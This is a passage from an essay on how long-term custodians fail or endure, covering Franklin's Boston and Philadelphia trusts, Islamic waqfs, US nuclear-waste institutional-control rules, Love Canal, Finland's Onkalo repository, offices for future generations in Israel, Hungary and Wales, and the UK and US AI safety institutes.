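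### The borrowers disappear

Boston lent almost all of its fund in the first few years, but qualified applicants had become scarcer by 1811. Less than 6% of the fund was on loan in 1836 and less than 1% in 1866. Boston made its last loan to a tradesman in 1886. These figures come from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), which attributes the fall in lending to a shortage of guarantors, economic change and the decline of apprenticeship.

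The first of these causes was self-reinforcing, because each time a guarantor had to pay, other citizens became less willing to sign. By the early 1830s Boston was making about one loan a year. Factories also reduced demand for the loans, since a young man who went to work in one had no business to set up and often no apprenticeship to complete. The managers relaxed the rules to admit anyone who was "simply a mechanic", according to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, but demand still dried up.

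Franklin's fixed numbers also caused trouble. By 1873 his loan limit of about $300 was too small to start a business in Philadelphia, and officials wanted permission to lend $600. Other lenders may also have been charging less than his 5% interest by then. California's flat minimum deposits for graves went out of date in the same way.

This was mission drift, but it's hard to blame the managers for all of it. They had no apprentices to lend to, and insurance deposits at least kept the money safe. But they can be blamed for making no loans of any kind from Boston's remaining fund for more than seventy years after 1886.

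### Who controlled the money

The centenary attracted rival claims because there was finally enough money to fight over. In September 1890 Franklin's descendants asked a Philadelphia court to give them the fund, and they soon tried the same in Boston. They argued that the law didn't allow a private trust to last so long, and that charging interest meant it wasn't a charity. They also complained that the trustees had been negligent, which was true but a poor reason to give the family the money. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected their appeal in 1892 without having to decide whether Franklin's scheme was valid. Heydrick wrote for the court in *Franklin's Estate* that the city had no legal power to hold money in trust for private heirs, so it couldn't have become their trustee by accident.

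Franklin had named the town of Boston as trustee, but Boston became a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen. The city's aldermen took their place, and nobody settled whether they were entitled to do so until the fund was due to pay for something. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* reports that the managers chose a site for a trade school in 1895, but the city treasurer challenged their right to spend the money, and they then held no meeting for almost three years. In 1903 the state's highest court held that the aldermen, who had helped run the fund for about eighty years, had no powers over it. The court appointed new managers in 1904, and the school opened in 1908, seventeen years after the money fell due.

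Rapid changes in Philadelphia's city government had made it impossible to look after Franklin's fund and other trusts consistently, so in 1869 influential citizens persuaded the state legislature to create the Board of City Trusts. The separate board gave the trusts more continuity but didn't find borrowers for them.

### Changing a trust through the courts

The usual legal remedy for an outdated charity is cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". It lets a court redirect a charitable trust to a new purpose close to the old one when the old one has become impossible, illegal or impracticable. Traditionally, the donor must also have had a general charitable intention beyond the project that failed.

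A court can change a trust's terms only if someone asks it to, and the law limits who can ask. In a 2025 case about a different trust, the Massachusetts Appeals Court held that the state's attorney general could bring a cy-près claim but that an organisation whose building was affected could not, although it could apply to join the case. Limiting who can sue protects charities from endless claims, but it also means that an outdated trust can carry on for decades if the attorney general is busy with other things.

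Boston's managers tried to avoid cy-près. By the 1950s they ran both the fund and the school, which needed money. They supported a 1958 state law that would have ended the trust early and given everything to the school. The law required the approval of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, which refused it in 1960. The managers argued that the loans were the trust's only purpose and had become impossible. The court replied that Franklin had also meant to make a gift to the people of 1991, and that this was still possible. It noted that under cy-près the school would have had to "take its chances with other charities".

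The court did leave room to use the income in the meantime. Carosa describes a later reinterpretation that counted medical and science students as "artificers", Franklin's word for skilled tradesmen. They no longer had to be married, and they paid 2% interest while studying and 5% after graduation. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, reports that 1,749 young people borrowed $3,476,000 between 1962 and 1976. Medical students aren't much like the tradesmen Franklin had in mind, but the money was again helping young people who had little of their own.

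In 1977 state legislators considered a bill to give the fund to Boston University when the trust expired. The court advised that this would be unconstitutional, because only courts may apply cy-près.

### What the money paid for

At the centenary, Boston put its share toward the Franklin Union, a technical school. A delay in spending the money had let it grow to about $439,000, almost exactly what the school cost to build and equip, and Andrew Carnegie matched it with an endowment. According to *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, Philadelphia gave $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum.

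The Boston trust ended on 30 June 1991, and the school claimed the remaining $4.6 million under the failed 1958 law. Greaney's opinion for the court in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) rejected the claim and left the money to the city and the state, as Franklin had asked. The school's president told the Boston Globe that the school lived "hand to mouth" (Nealon, 1993). The legislature then passed a law giving the school the money anyway. The school, now called Franklin Cummings Tech, has about 1,200 students and moved into a new $75 million building in January 2026, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Franklin Cummings Tech debuts $75 million facility in Nubian Square* (2026).

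Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending the money on a party with the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. The city then planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism, but after the public protested, it chose to fund training for young people in trades and applied science. Some of Pennsylvania's larger share went to community foundations, according to Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?*, and the Franklin Institute received $850,000.

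Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, judges the trusts a failure on Franklin's own terms because the managers in both cities stopped lending continuously to tradesmen. That is right about the loans but understates what the trusts achieved. The two gifts of $4,444 each helped hundreds of early borrowers start businesses and helped create a popular museum and a school that still teaches trades. Few of the custodians described so far did as much for people born a century later.

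### The waqf and the cost of fixed terms

Islamic law has a much older form of permanent endowment, the waqf. An owner dedicates property, usually land or buildings, and the rent pays for a service such as a mosque, a school or a fountain. The founding deed names the service and often fixes details such as the number of staff and their pay. A caretaker carries out the deed under a judge's supervision.

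The economist Timur Kuran argued in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that this rigidity eventually made the waqf ineffective. Founders wanted to protect their property from rulers, who were reluctant to seize anything sacred, and in return they committed it permanently to a stated purpose. A caretaker generally couldn't move the money to a more useful service or merge the waqf with another to build something larger. This mattered little while cities' needs changed slowly, but as they changed faster, more wealth was stuck in services that were no longer the most needed. Kuran contrasts the waqf with European corporations, which could rewrite their own rules.

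The main reply is that waqfs were more flexible in practice than on paper. Founders could reserve the right to change the terms. Judges let caretakers exchange a ruined building for a better one, or grant long leases to pay for repairs. Ottoman courts accepted waqfs made of cash, which caretakers lent at a return, much as Franklin's managers were supposed to. Many waqfs lasted for centuries, so at least some must have been able to adapt.

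Kuran knew about these exceptions and thought they were slow, costly and open to bribery. The exchanges partly support him. In Cairo under the Mamluk sultans, powerful men used compliant judges to swap worse buildings for valuable endowed ones. Longevity is also weak evidence against him, since a waqf can keep its property for 300 years and still spend the rent on something nobody needs. But his critics are right that the written deed is a poor guide to what happened, and the harm from this rigidity probably varied a great deal between places and periods.

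### Fixed or changeable terms

Cairo's exchanges and Franklin's trusts show the same dilemma. Terms that nobody can change go out of date, but a power to change them attracts people who want the money. Franklin's heirs wanted it for themselves, the Boston managers for the school they ran, and Philadelphia's mayor for a party. Some of these plans were much better than others, but each came from someone who already had a use for the money. People who write the rules for amending an AI company's governance have to choose between the same two risks.

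The best compromise in Boston was to let a court with no claim on the fund decide. In 1960, the court protected the gift to later generations when the managers, the legislature, the city council and the mayor had all agreed to spend it early. But courts are slow, and they wait for someone to bring a case. Franklin could have avoided some of the trouble by fixing the purpose of helping young people start out in skilled work, and letting the managers set the loan limits, interest rate and marriage rule.

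To prevent such delays, a committee for Philadelphia's new fund is supposed to meet every decade or so to check whether the fund still serves Franklin's intentions. On that schedule, a committee in Boston would have met about seven times during the period when the fund there made no loans.

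## Nuclear waste: planning for the guardians to disappear

Franklin correctly assumed that Boston and Philadelphia would still exist after 200 years. Some nuclear waste will stay dangerous for far longer, and nobody can assume that its guardians will still exist for all that time. Plutonium-239, which forms in reactor fuel, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it will remain after 10,000 years. Even a guard force with an annual failure rate of 0.1% would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long.

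American regulators therefore decided in the 1980s that a disposal site must stay safe after its guards are gone. They want the guards to stay as long as possible, but nobody may count on them for more than 100 years when calculating whether a site is safe.

### Guards, markers and rock

Institutional control is protection that depends on people continuing to guard, monitor or restrict a site. Active control requires ongoing work at the site, such as patrolling a fence or repairing a cover. Passive control relies on information left for later generations, such as stone markers, archives and land records. The remaining protection comes from barriers that work without people, such as a metal canister or several hundred metres of rock.

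| Protection | Examples | What US rules assume or require |
|---|---|---|
| Active control | Guards, monitoring, repairs | Counts for 100 years at most |
| Passive control | Markers, archives, land records | Counts for several hundred years at most, and never rules out intrusion |
| Engineered barriers | Canisters, seals | Almost no release for 300 to 1,000 years, then very slow release |
| Rock | Salt, granite | Much of the protection over 10,000 years |

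The rules behind the table date from different years and cover different sites, but they all rely least on protection that requires daily work.

Nuclear waste suits this approach because it only has to stay where it is, whereas frozen bodies and stored seeds need regular attention.

### Where the hundred years came from

Two federal rules set the limit. The first covers low-level waste, such as contaminated filters, tools and clothing, which operators bury near the surface. FindLaw's *Institutional requirements* gives the rule's text, under which institutional controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after the site's owner takes control. The owner must be a state or the federal government.

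The second rule covers spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive or long-lived waste. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* tells operators to maintain active controls for as long as practicable, but to leave them out of safety calculations after 100 years. It exempts sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has comparable rules. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, commits the federal government to keeping ownership of the disposal sites, but planners must still assume that the government's active controls stop preventing leaks after a century.

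Neither agency justified the number with a count of past institutional failures. The Environmental Protection Agency suggested 100 years in 1978, and most commenters supported it. The agency later proposed to allow "a few hundred years", but many people objected that this was too long, and it went back to 100, as it explained in the Federal Register (1985). Its underlying reason was that human controls didn't seem reliable enough for waste that stays dangerous so long.

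The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) cites a similar consensus from public comments and four regional workshops. Some commenters wanted 300 years, arguing that a state or federal government could reasonably be expected to survive that long and that the shorter limit made disposal more expensive. The Commission replied that the question was how long a government should be expected to provide care, not how long it could survive.

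The history of other custodians supports that reply, because it shows that a government can survive for a long time while neglecting a particular duty. Boston's government survived the seventy years in which Franklin's fund made no loans, and Kansas had cemetery laws for decades before anyone could inspect the cemeteries' books.

For low-level waste, the Commission could match the length of the guardian's duty to how long the guardian was likely to keep watch. Caesium-137, common in this waste, has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about a tenth of it is left after a century. According to the Commission's explanation, reproduced on FindLaw, the two less hazardous classes, A and B, decay to an acceptable level within the 100 years and so need no special protection against intruders. Class C waste takes longer, so operators have to bury it at least five metres deep or put a durable barrier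 over it. The Commission also required lasting markers and suggested granite.

The Commission could not make a site operator set up a fund for care after the licence ended. It could only require proof that the operator and the landowner had agreed who would pay, and it asked Congress for more authority. California's cemetery regulator, by contrast, can require a deposit for every grave.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now revising these low-level waste rules. Its proposal would let operators use site-specific analyses to justify accepting a broader range of waste, including some too radioactive for Class C (*NRC Proposes Major Update to Radioactive Waste Disposal Rules*, 2026). The proposal also includes graded compliance periods (American Nuclear Society, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026). A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts publication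 of the final rule on 15 December 2026.

### Ten thousand years without a guard

For the most dangerous waste, the Environmental Protection Agency limited how much radioactivity could escape over 10,000 years. It chose that period because it was long enough to distinguish good sites from poor ones, but short enough that major geological changes were unlikely. For waste from 100,000 tons of reactor fuel, the limit corresponds to an estimated 1,000 early cancer deaths over that period, or an average of one every ten years.

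The agency defended this by estimating how many people the original uranium ore would have killed if nobody had mined it. Its estimates ranged from 10 to 100,000 deaths, which is too wide to settle much. The agency warned that its death estimates were useful for comparing risks and shouldn't be read as predictions.

It didn't trust the calculations alone, so it also required several kinds of barrier, permanent markers and widespread records. It discouraged sites with valuable minerals because people drilling for them are the most likely to break into a forgotten repository.

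Salt formations keep flowing water away from waste unusually well, but people also mine salt and look for other resources nearby. If planners had to assume that everyone would forget the repository, they might reject the rock that isolates waste best. The agency therefore let them assume that markers and records would make intrusion less likely. The later rule in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls* limits the credit planners can take for this to several hundred years and lets the agency reduce it over time.

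Even good records don't guarantee that anyone will look at them. The Federal Register notice points out that exploratory drillers sometimes drill in places they would have avoided if they had found and properly evaluated existing information.

Several states also wanted long-term monitoring. The agency agreed, but noted that even a poor repository would probably release nothing measurable for several hundred years, so people would be unlikely to keep radioactivity detectors running long enough to be useful. It suggested measurements that would give results sooner, such as tracking harmless tracers in groundwater or the slight rise of the land as the waste heats the rock. People at the Karolinska Institute learned to ignore an alarm system after frequent false alarms, and people could easily learn to ignore a detector that never goes off for 300 years.

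### The fuel that nobody collected

The agency's 1982 proposal also called for prompt disposal, so that the waste wouldn't depend on human care indefinitely. The agency dropped this requirement in 1985 because Congress had passed a law with a timetable for building repositories. The Department of Energy was due to start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998. It didn't, and the United States still has no permanent repository for that fuel. More than 90,000 tons of it are in storage, mostly at reactor sites, and the government has paid the companies over $10 billion in damages.

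The fuel therefore depends on active control, which the disposal rules treat as unreliable. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *50 Years of Power* (2026) criticises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of continued storage. The analysis covers periods up to 140 and 240 years from a reactor's start, as well as an indefinite period. For all three, it assumes that guards stay on duty and that somebody repackages the fuel when necessary.

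The Committee has long campaigned against nuclear projects, but it has found a real inconsistency. The Commission responds that it expects a repository to open eventually, so indefinite storage is only a fallback. A federal appeals court upheld the analysis in 2016. But the country has been using the fallback since 1998, and each further delay makes a store designed to be temporary more like a permanent one.

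### The Energy Department's contaminated sites

The Department of Energy also has to look after land that nuclear weapons work contaminated. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) examined the department's plans. The department expected that 109 of its 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It had already spent about $50 billion on cleanup and expected to spend another $151 billion to $195 billion.

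The department planned to rely on fences, land restrictions, monitoring and maintenance after the clean-up. Its officials regarded these measures as cheap, but the Council thought nobody could estimate their cost with confidence. Counting only the routine work also left out the cost of a failure, such as waste spreading unexpectedly into an aquifer.

There were already reasons to expect failures. At some sites, underground contamination had moved further than the department predicted. Engineers had little data on how long barriers would last, and pumping out and treating polluted groundwater could take decades or centuries. Denver was also growing towards the Rocky Flats weapons plant, and Las Vegas might one day want water from near the Nevada Test Site, where the government had exploded nuclear bombs.

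The Council found "no convincing evidence" that institutional controls were reliable over the long term. It told the department to assume that many of its controls and physical barriers would eventually fail, and that much of what scientists believed about the waste's behaviour might be wrong. The doubts about barriers matter because a cover over shallow waste needs people to inspect, repair and sometimes completely replace it. Waste buried in deep rock may not need maintenance, but most of these sites don't have that protection.

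Other things being equal, the Council preferred to remove contamination, because waste that is no longer there doesn't need guarding. Where that wasn't possible, it wanted overlapping protections and more than one organisation responsible for the same task. It also recommended regular reviews, stable funding and continued research, so that later managers could use better clean-up methods as they appeared.

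Most of this advice is sensible but a little circular. An institution that is likely to lose interest is also likely to stop reviewing its own work and paying for research. The Council recognised that it couldn't guarantee even short-term success without continued funding. In 2003 the department created a separate, permanent Office of Legacy Management, which now looks after roughly a hundred sites but still depends on Congress for its budget.

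### Love Canal

The failure at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, took only 25 years, and the people responsible had a written warning. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker chemical company put about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an unfinished canal from the 1890s and covered it with clay.

In April 1953 Hooker sold the land to the city's school board for one dollar. The deed stated that the ground contained chemical waste, and it made the board responsible for the risk. These terms warned the board, but they were also an attempt to protect Hooker from lawsuits.

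The board needed land for a growing population. When builders ran into buried chemicals, it moved the planned school a short distance and carried on. The school opened in 1955. Two years later, Hooker's representatives urged the board not to sell the surrounding land for housing, because digging could disturb the waste. The board later disposed of the land it didn't need. Builders put up homes along the edges of the old canal, and workers laying sewers and roads cut through the clay that held the waste in.

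Much of the neighbouring land had never belonged to Hooker, so many buyers had no reason to see the warning in the 1953 deed. In the mid-1970s heavy rain and snow raised the groundwater, and chemicals seeped into gardens and basements. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency on 2 August 1978, and President Carter declared a federal emergency five days later. The state moved out about 240 families that year. A second federal emergency, in May 1980, allowed several hundred more to leave. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up abandoned toxic sites.

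Love Canal suggests that preserving records isn't enough. The deed survived, and the school board understood its warning well enough to move a building. But the board still wanted a school, and the families who most needed the warning weren't parties to the sale. Better archives wouldn't have solved either problem, but an enforced law against building there might have.

Most of the waste is still in the ground. A cover keeps rain out, and drains carry contaminated water to a treatment plant run for Occidental, the company that bought Hooker. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the site from its priority clean-up list in 2004 but still reviews it every five years. People live nearby again, and their safety depends on this work, which has no planned end date.

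### Onkalo and the problem of remembering

Finland has gone furthest towards a spent-fuel repository that needs no guardian. The repository, Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres down in ancient bedrock on the island of Olkiluoto. Posiva, which is owned by two Finnish power companies, plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and fill in the tunnels. It expects to keep adding fuel for about a century before closing the site, so even this design needs a competent custodian until then.

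Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021. The Finnish safety regulator was supposed to finish its review in 2023 but got extensions, eventually to the end of 2025. In August 2024 Posiva began a trial run of the process without real spent fuel.

The main scientific dispute has been over the copper. Some Swedish researchers argued that it could corrode faster than expected in oxygen-free water, and in 2018 a Swedish court wanted more evidence before approving a repository of the same design. The government accepted the developer's further evidence and approved the project in 2022. An error in the predicted corrosion rate would be hard to notice after closure, which is why the design doesn't depend on the copper alone.

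Even a repository that works unattended is safer if people know where it is. From 2011 to 2018, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran a project on keeping records and memory across generations. Earlier researchers had put much of their effort into monuments that could warn people thousands of years from now. The project favoured using many methods together, some that rely on each generation telling the next and others that could survive a long break in that chain.

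The project's proposals included a Key Information File, a short document describing a repository in plain language. Many different institutions would keep the file, and a larger set of essential records would hold the technical details. The Agency has since set up a working party to continue the work.

### The case for keeping watch

Some people oppose burying the waste and planning for our own absence. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, favours "rolling stewardship", in which each generation keeps the waste accessible, repairs the containers and trains its successors. Access makes a leaking container much easier to fix, and later generations may find a better treatment or want the fuel for energy. Regular work also preserves knowledge that an archive may not.

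The Netherlands has adopted a limited version of this approach. It plans to keep its waste in buildings above ground for at least 100 years and open a repository around 2130, funded partly by investment returns earned in the meantime. The delay makes sense for a country with little waste, but its success depends on those returns and on officials in the 2120s carrying out a plan they didn't make.

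Under permanent care, one bad period can undo centuries of good work. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, while spent fuel was stored outdoors in containers. Permanent care also makes people pay to guard waste from electricity they never used. The case for permanent care would be stronger if AI could provide guards that never retire or lose interest, but somebody would still have to maintain and control them.

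In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency required that recovery of nuclear waste remain possible for a reasonable time after disposal, though not that it be easy or cheap. Public comments on the proposal had been about evenly divided. Opponents feared that making recovery easier would weaken the repository or tempt people to dig up the fuel for its energy. An ordinary mined repository already met the requirement, because future engineers could dig back in, but injecting liquid waste deep underground might not. French law goes further and requires the country's planned deep repository to be reversible for at least a century.

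This compromise keeps most of the benefit of human care without depending on it. Later generations can pay to reopen the repository if they are richer and more skilled, but they don't have to do anything if they are poorer or have forgotten about it. The National Research Council used a similar test for leaving a clean-up to later generations. It thought this was reasonable where the risks were low or today's methods were impractical or too costly, but wrong where a manageable problem would foreseeably become much harder. Keeping spent fuel in outdoor containers indefinitely probably fails that test, because the containers will age whether or not anyone is there to replace them.

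## Government offices for future generations and for AI safety

Most of the people who will live near America's stored nuclear fuel in 2126 haven't been born yet, so they have no say in what happens to it. A few countries have tried to help people in this position by appointing an official to speak for them when parliaments and ministries make decisions. That official is a kind of custodian, but a vulnerable one, because the government the official monitors also sets the office's budget and can change the law that governs it.

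The usual argument for these offices is that long-term policies cost money before the next election and bring benefits after it, so a politician can gain by postponing them or by abandoning the ones a predecessor started. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* quotes a former head of Spain's budget office, who defended cutting investment in research because it was "no profitable option in the short term". But the paper also notes that democracies vary greatly in how much they borrow and how well they preserve their forests, so elections can't fully explain short-term policymaking.

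Some countries let unelected officials make or monitor certain decisions. Central banks can make decisions themselves, whereas offices for future generations mostly advise and monitor. Other countries bind politicians with rules that are hard to break, such as a constitutional clause or a fund reserved for one purpose. Courts in the Netherlands, Chile and the Philippines have enforced such constitutional clauses. González-Ricoy thinks binding rules generally work better than watchdogs.

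A watchdog that parliament created by ordinary law is easy to remove, because a later majority can abolish it the same way. Future generations, who would lose most, can't protest. The new majority may also have a fair argument for abolishing it, since voters elected the majority and not the watchdog.

The figures in this table come from Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*.

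| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent office | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011 | Since 2016 |
| Staff | Up to 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Yearly budget | About €400,000 | Just under €1 million | About €1.9 million |
| Strongest power | Delaying a bill | Suspending a harmful official measure | Making public bodies justify a refusal |
| Outcome | Left vacant, then abolished | Put under a general ombudsman | On its second commissioner |

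### Israel

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, served as commissioner for five years. He received every bill that wasn't confidential, could propose bills of his own, and could demand documents from ministries. If a bill clearly affected future generations, the committee handling it had to ask for his opinion. He could decide how long he needed to prepare it, which gave him something close to a veto over budget bills with a deadline.

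Shoham rarely used his power to delay bills, and never formally. He wrote that a commissioner who delayed bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides" (quoted in Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017). But he did privately threaten government representatives with a delay to speed the passage of a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. Of the office's 166 legislative initiatives, 93 succeeded, though some of those might have passed without it.

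When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, although the law required a commissioner. Leaving the post empty was even easier than abolishing it, because no vote was needed. The Knesset formally abolished the post in 2010.

Members of the Knesset objected to the Commission's cost and to its authority over their work. The first objection is hard to take seriously, since the Commission cost 2 million shekels a year. The second had more substance. One member thought the Commission had gone beyond supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad", which is normally a job for elected representatives. But the Knesset could have removed the Commission's power of delay and kept it as an adviser.

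In 2021, five members of the Knesset proposed a bill to set up a new commission for future generations (Lasky, Raz and colleagues, 2021), but it didn't become law.

### Hungary

Hungary's office had much better legal protection. Electing or removing a commissioner took a two-thirds majority in parliament, the six-year term was longer than a parliament's, and the office had its own line in the state budget. Parliament created the office almost unanimously in 2007, after a long campaign by an environmental group. Supporters had won this broad agreement by narrowing the mandate from justice between generations to the environment. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as the first commissioner in May 2008.

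Fülöp could investigate complaints, enter a site where irreversible damage was imminent, and suspend an official measure that harmed the environment until somebody had reviewed its legality. He could also ask the Constitutional Court to examine a law. In its first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have paved over more land and increased pollution. It also helped secure state funding for agricultural gene databases.

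The two-thirds rule worked until Viktor Orbán's coalition won two thirds of the seats in the 2010 election. The coalition rewrote the constitution the following year. It placed the commissioner under a general ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and cut the office's powers and resources. Fülöp, who had also come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, resigned in September 2012.

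Hungary's office still exists, the new constitution mentions it, and its formal duties have hardly changed, but the deputy who now holds it can act only with the ombudsman's agreement. This counts against the idea that binding rules are safer than watchdogs, since Hungary had both and the same majority rewrote both. A higher voting threshold makes such a majority rarer but doesn't protect either one once that majority exists.

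### Wales

When the British government stopped funding a commission on sustainable development that also served Wales, the Welsh government quickly appointed its own commissioner. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 made the post permanent and widened its remit. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. Israel's office never had a second commissioner.

The commissioner advises public bodies on the long-term goals they must set and checks their progress, but can't delay a bill or suspend an official decision. A body that rejects a recommendation must give its reasons, which are then published. Rose and Hoffmann credit the commissioner's advice with strengthening the planning requirements for health departments, which must now put more weight on preventing illness.

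The act's effect is disputed. Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, found that it was influencing planning and daily decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given the act little or no explicit thought.

The Welsh office has probably lasted partly because it annoys fewer people. It deals mainly with administrators, who have to work with it, rather than with legislators, who could abolish it. It also grew out of a duty to plan for sustainable development that Wales had had for years. But the Welsh government still controls the office's budget and must approve its staff numbers, and both have fallen slightly.

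Whether an office survives doesn't depend only on how strong it is. Hungary's office lost its independence when Orbán's coalition remade the whole constitution, and a weaker office might have lost its independence too. All the members of Malta's committee, the Guardian of Future Generations, resigned in April 2015 because it had too little money to do its job. The committee wasn't regularly staffed again until December 2016, and its budget is still only €70,000 a year.

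The Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices have operated independently for about 19 years in total, and two of the three have failed. That is roughly a 10% annual failure rate, more than ten times the crude estimate for California's cemeteries. At that rate, an office has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the Israeli and Hungarian offices are famous partly because they failed.

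### From AI safety to AI security

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither had a statute establishing it. The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million and was part of the technology department. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first budget.

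In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, crime, and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for security risks, but Lutnick also told it to assess foreign rivals' systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

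One reading is that both institutes drifted from their mission. The word "safety" disappeared from both names within four months, and people rejected by a biased hiring program lost a government office that might have helped them. The other reading is that a small institute can't test for everything and does better work on a short list of severe risks.

In Britain, the evidence since then mostly favours the second reading. By October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest models and helping to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government was also considering legal protections against AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute still appeared committed to safety in November, when it warned that current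 safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The American change looks more like drift, because it added a second beneficiary. The Center is supposed to protect the public from dangerous models, including American ones, and also to defend American companies abroad. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its criticisms may well have been right, but outsiders now have reason to wonder whether it would be as blunt about an American company.

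In both countries a minister changed the remit without a vote in the legislature. Another minister could remove loss of control from the British institute's work as easily as Kyle removed bias.

### A well-funded institute without a law

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the British institute an additional £120 million, enough to run the Welsh commissioner's office for 75 years. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has over a hundred technical experts.

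The institute's place in government is much less settled. In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the three-year-old technology department in his first week. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Experts worried that the reorganisation scattered AI policy across several departments (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). One consultant expected to get nothing done before September or October.

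The institute seems to have fared well after its department was abolished. By late November its directors were writing to the prime minister about the growing risks, though the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described it as part of the old department. But its new position depends on Burnham's interest. A less interested prime minister could move it again, or let its budget shrink, without repealing any law.

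Kyle said in 2024 that he would legislate to make the institute more independent. Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a case for waiting, since Britain can't control models that companies develop and release abroad. But an international agreement could take years, and until then the institute will have no dedicated AI law to support it.

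Narayan compared the institute to Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but the institute lacks the powers Parliament gave those inspectors to enter mills and punish owners. In October 2026 Narayan could only urge AI companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks.

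The factory inspectorate is also an encouraging precedent for a state custodian. It kept its own identity until the 1970s, when it became part of the Health and Safety Executive, which still inspects workplaces. A statute backed it, and the workers it protected could eventually vote, join unions and complain about a bad inspector, whereas people born in 2100 have no such influence over the AI Security Institute today.

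The institute also has reason to be cautious because it needs companies to cooperate with its tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Shoham was in a similar position in Israel, where he avoided using his strongest power for fear of losing his office.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact. He wants to conclude it through the G20, a forum of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

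- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham was reacting to the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

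The third guardrail comes closest to providing what earlier custodians lacked, because it would let someone other than the developer check the work. But the proposal doesn't yet specify an inspector or a penalty for a company that refuses inspection. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, so for now the checking depends on their consent. The G20 can't easily provide an inspector or a penalty, because it has no permanent staff and its declarations aren't legally binding. Each government would have to pass and enforce its own rules.

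The agreement would also need to include the countries where most leading developers are based. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Getting them to sign may require vague wording, much as Hungary's campaigners had to narrow their office's mandate to win a broad majority.

No other international body is an obvious enforcer. In August 2025 the United Nations agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but the panel's job is to assess evidence rather than inspect companies.

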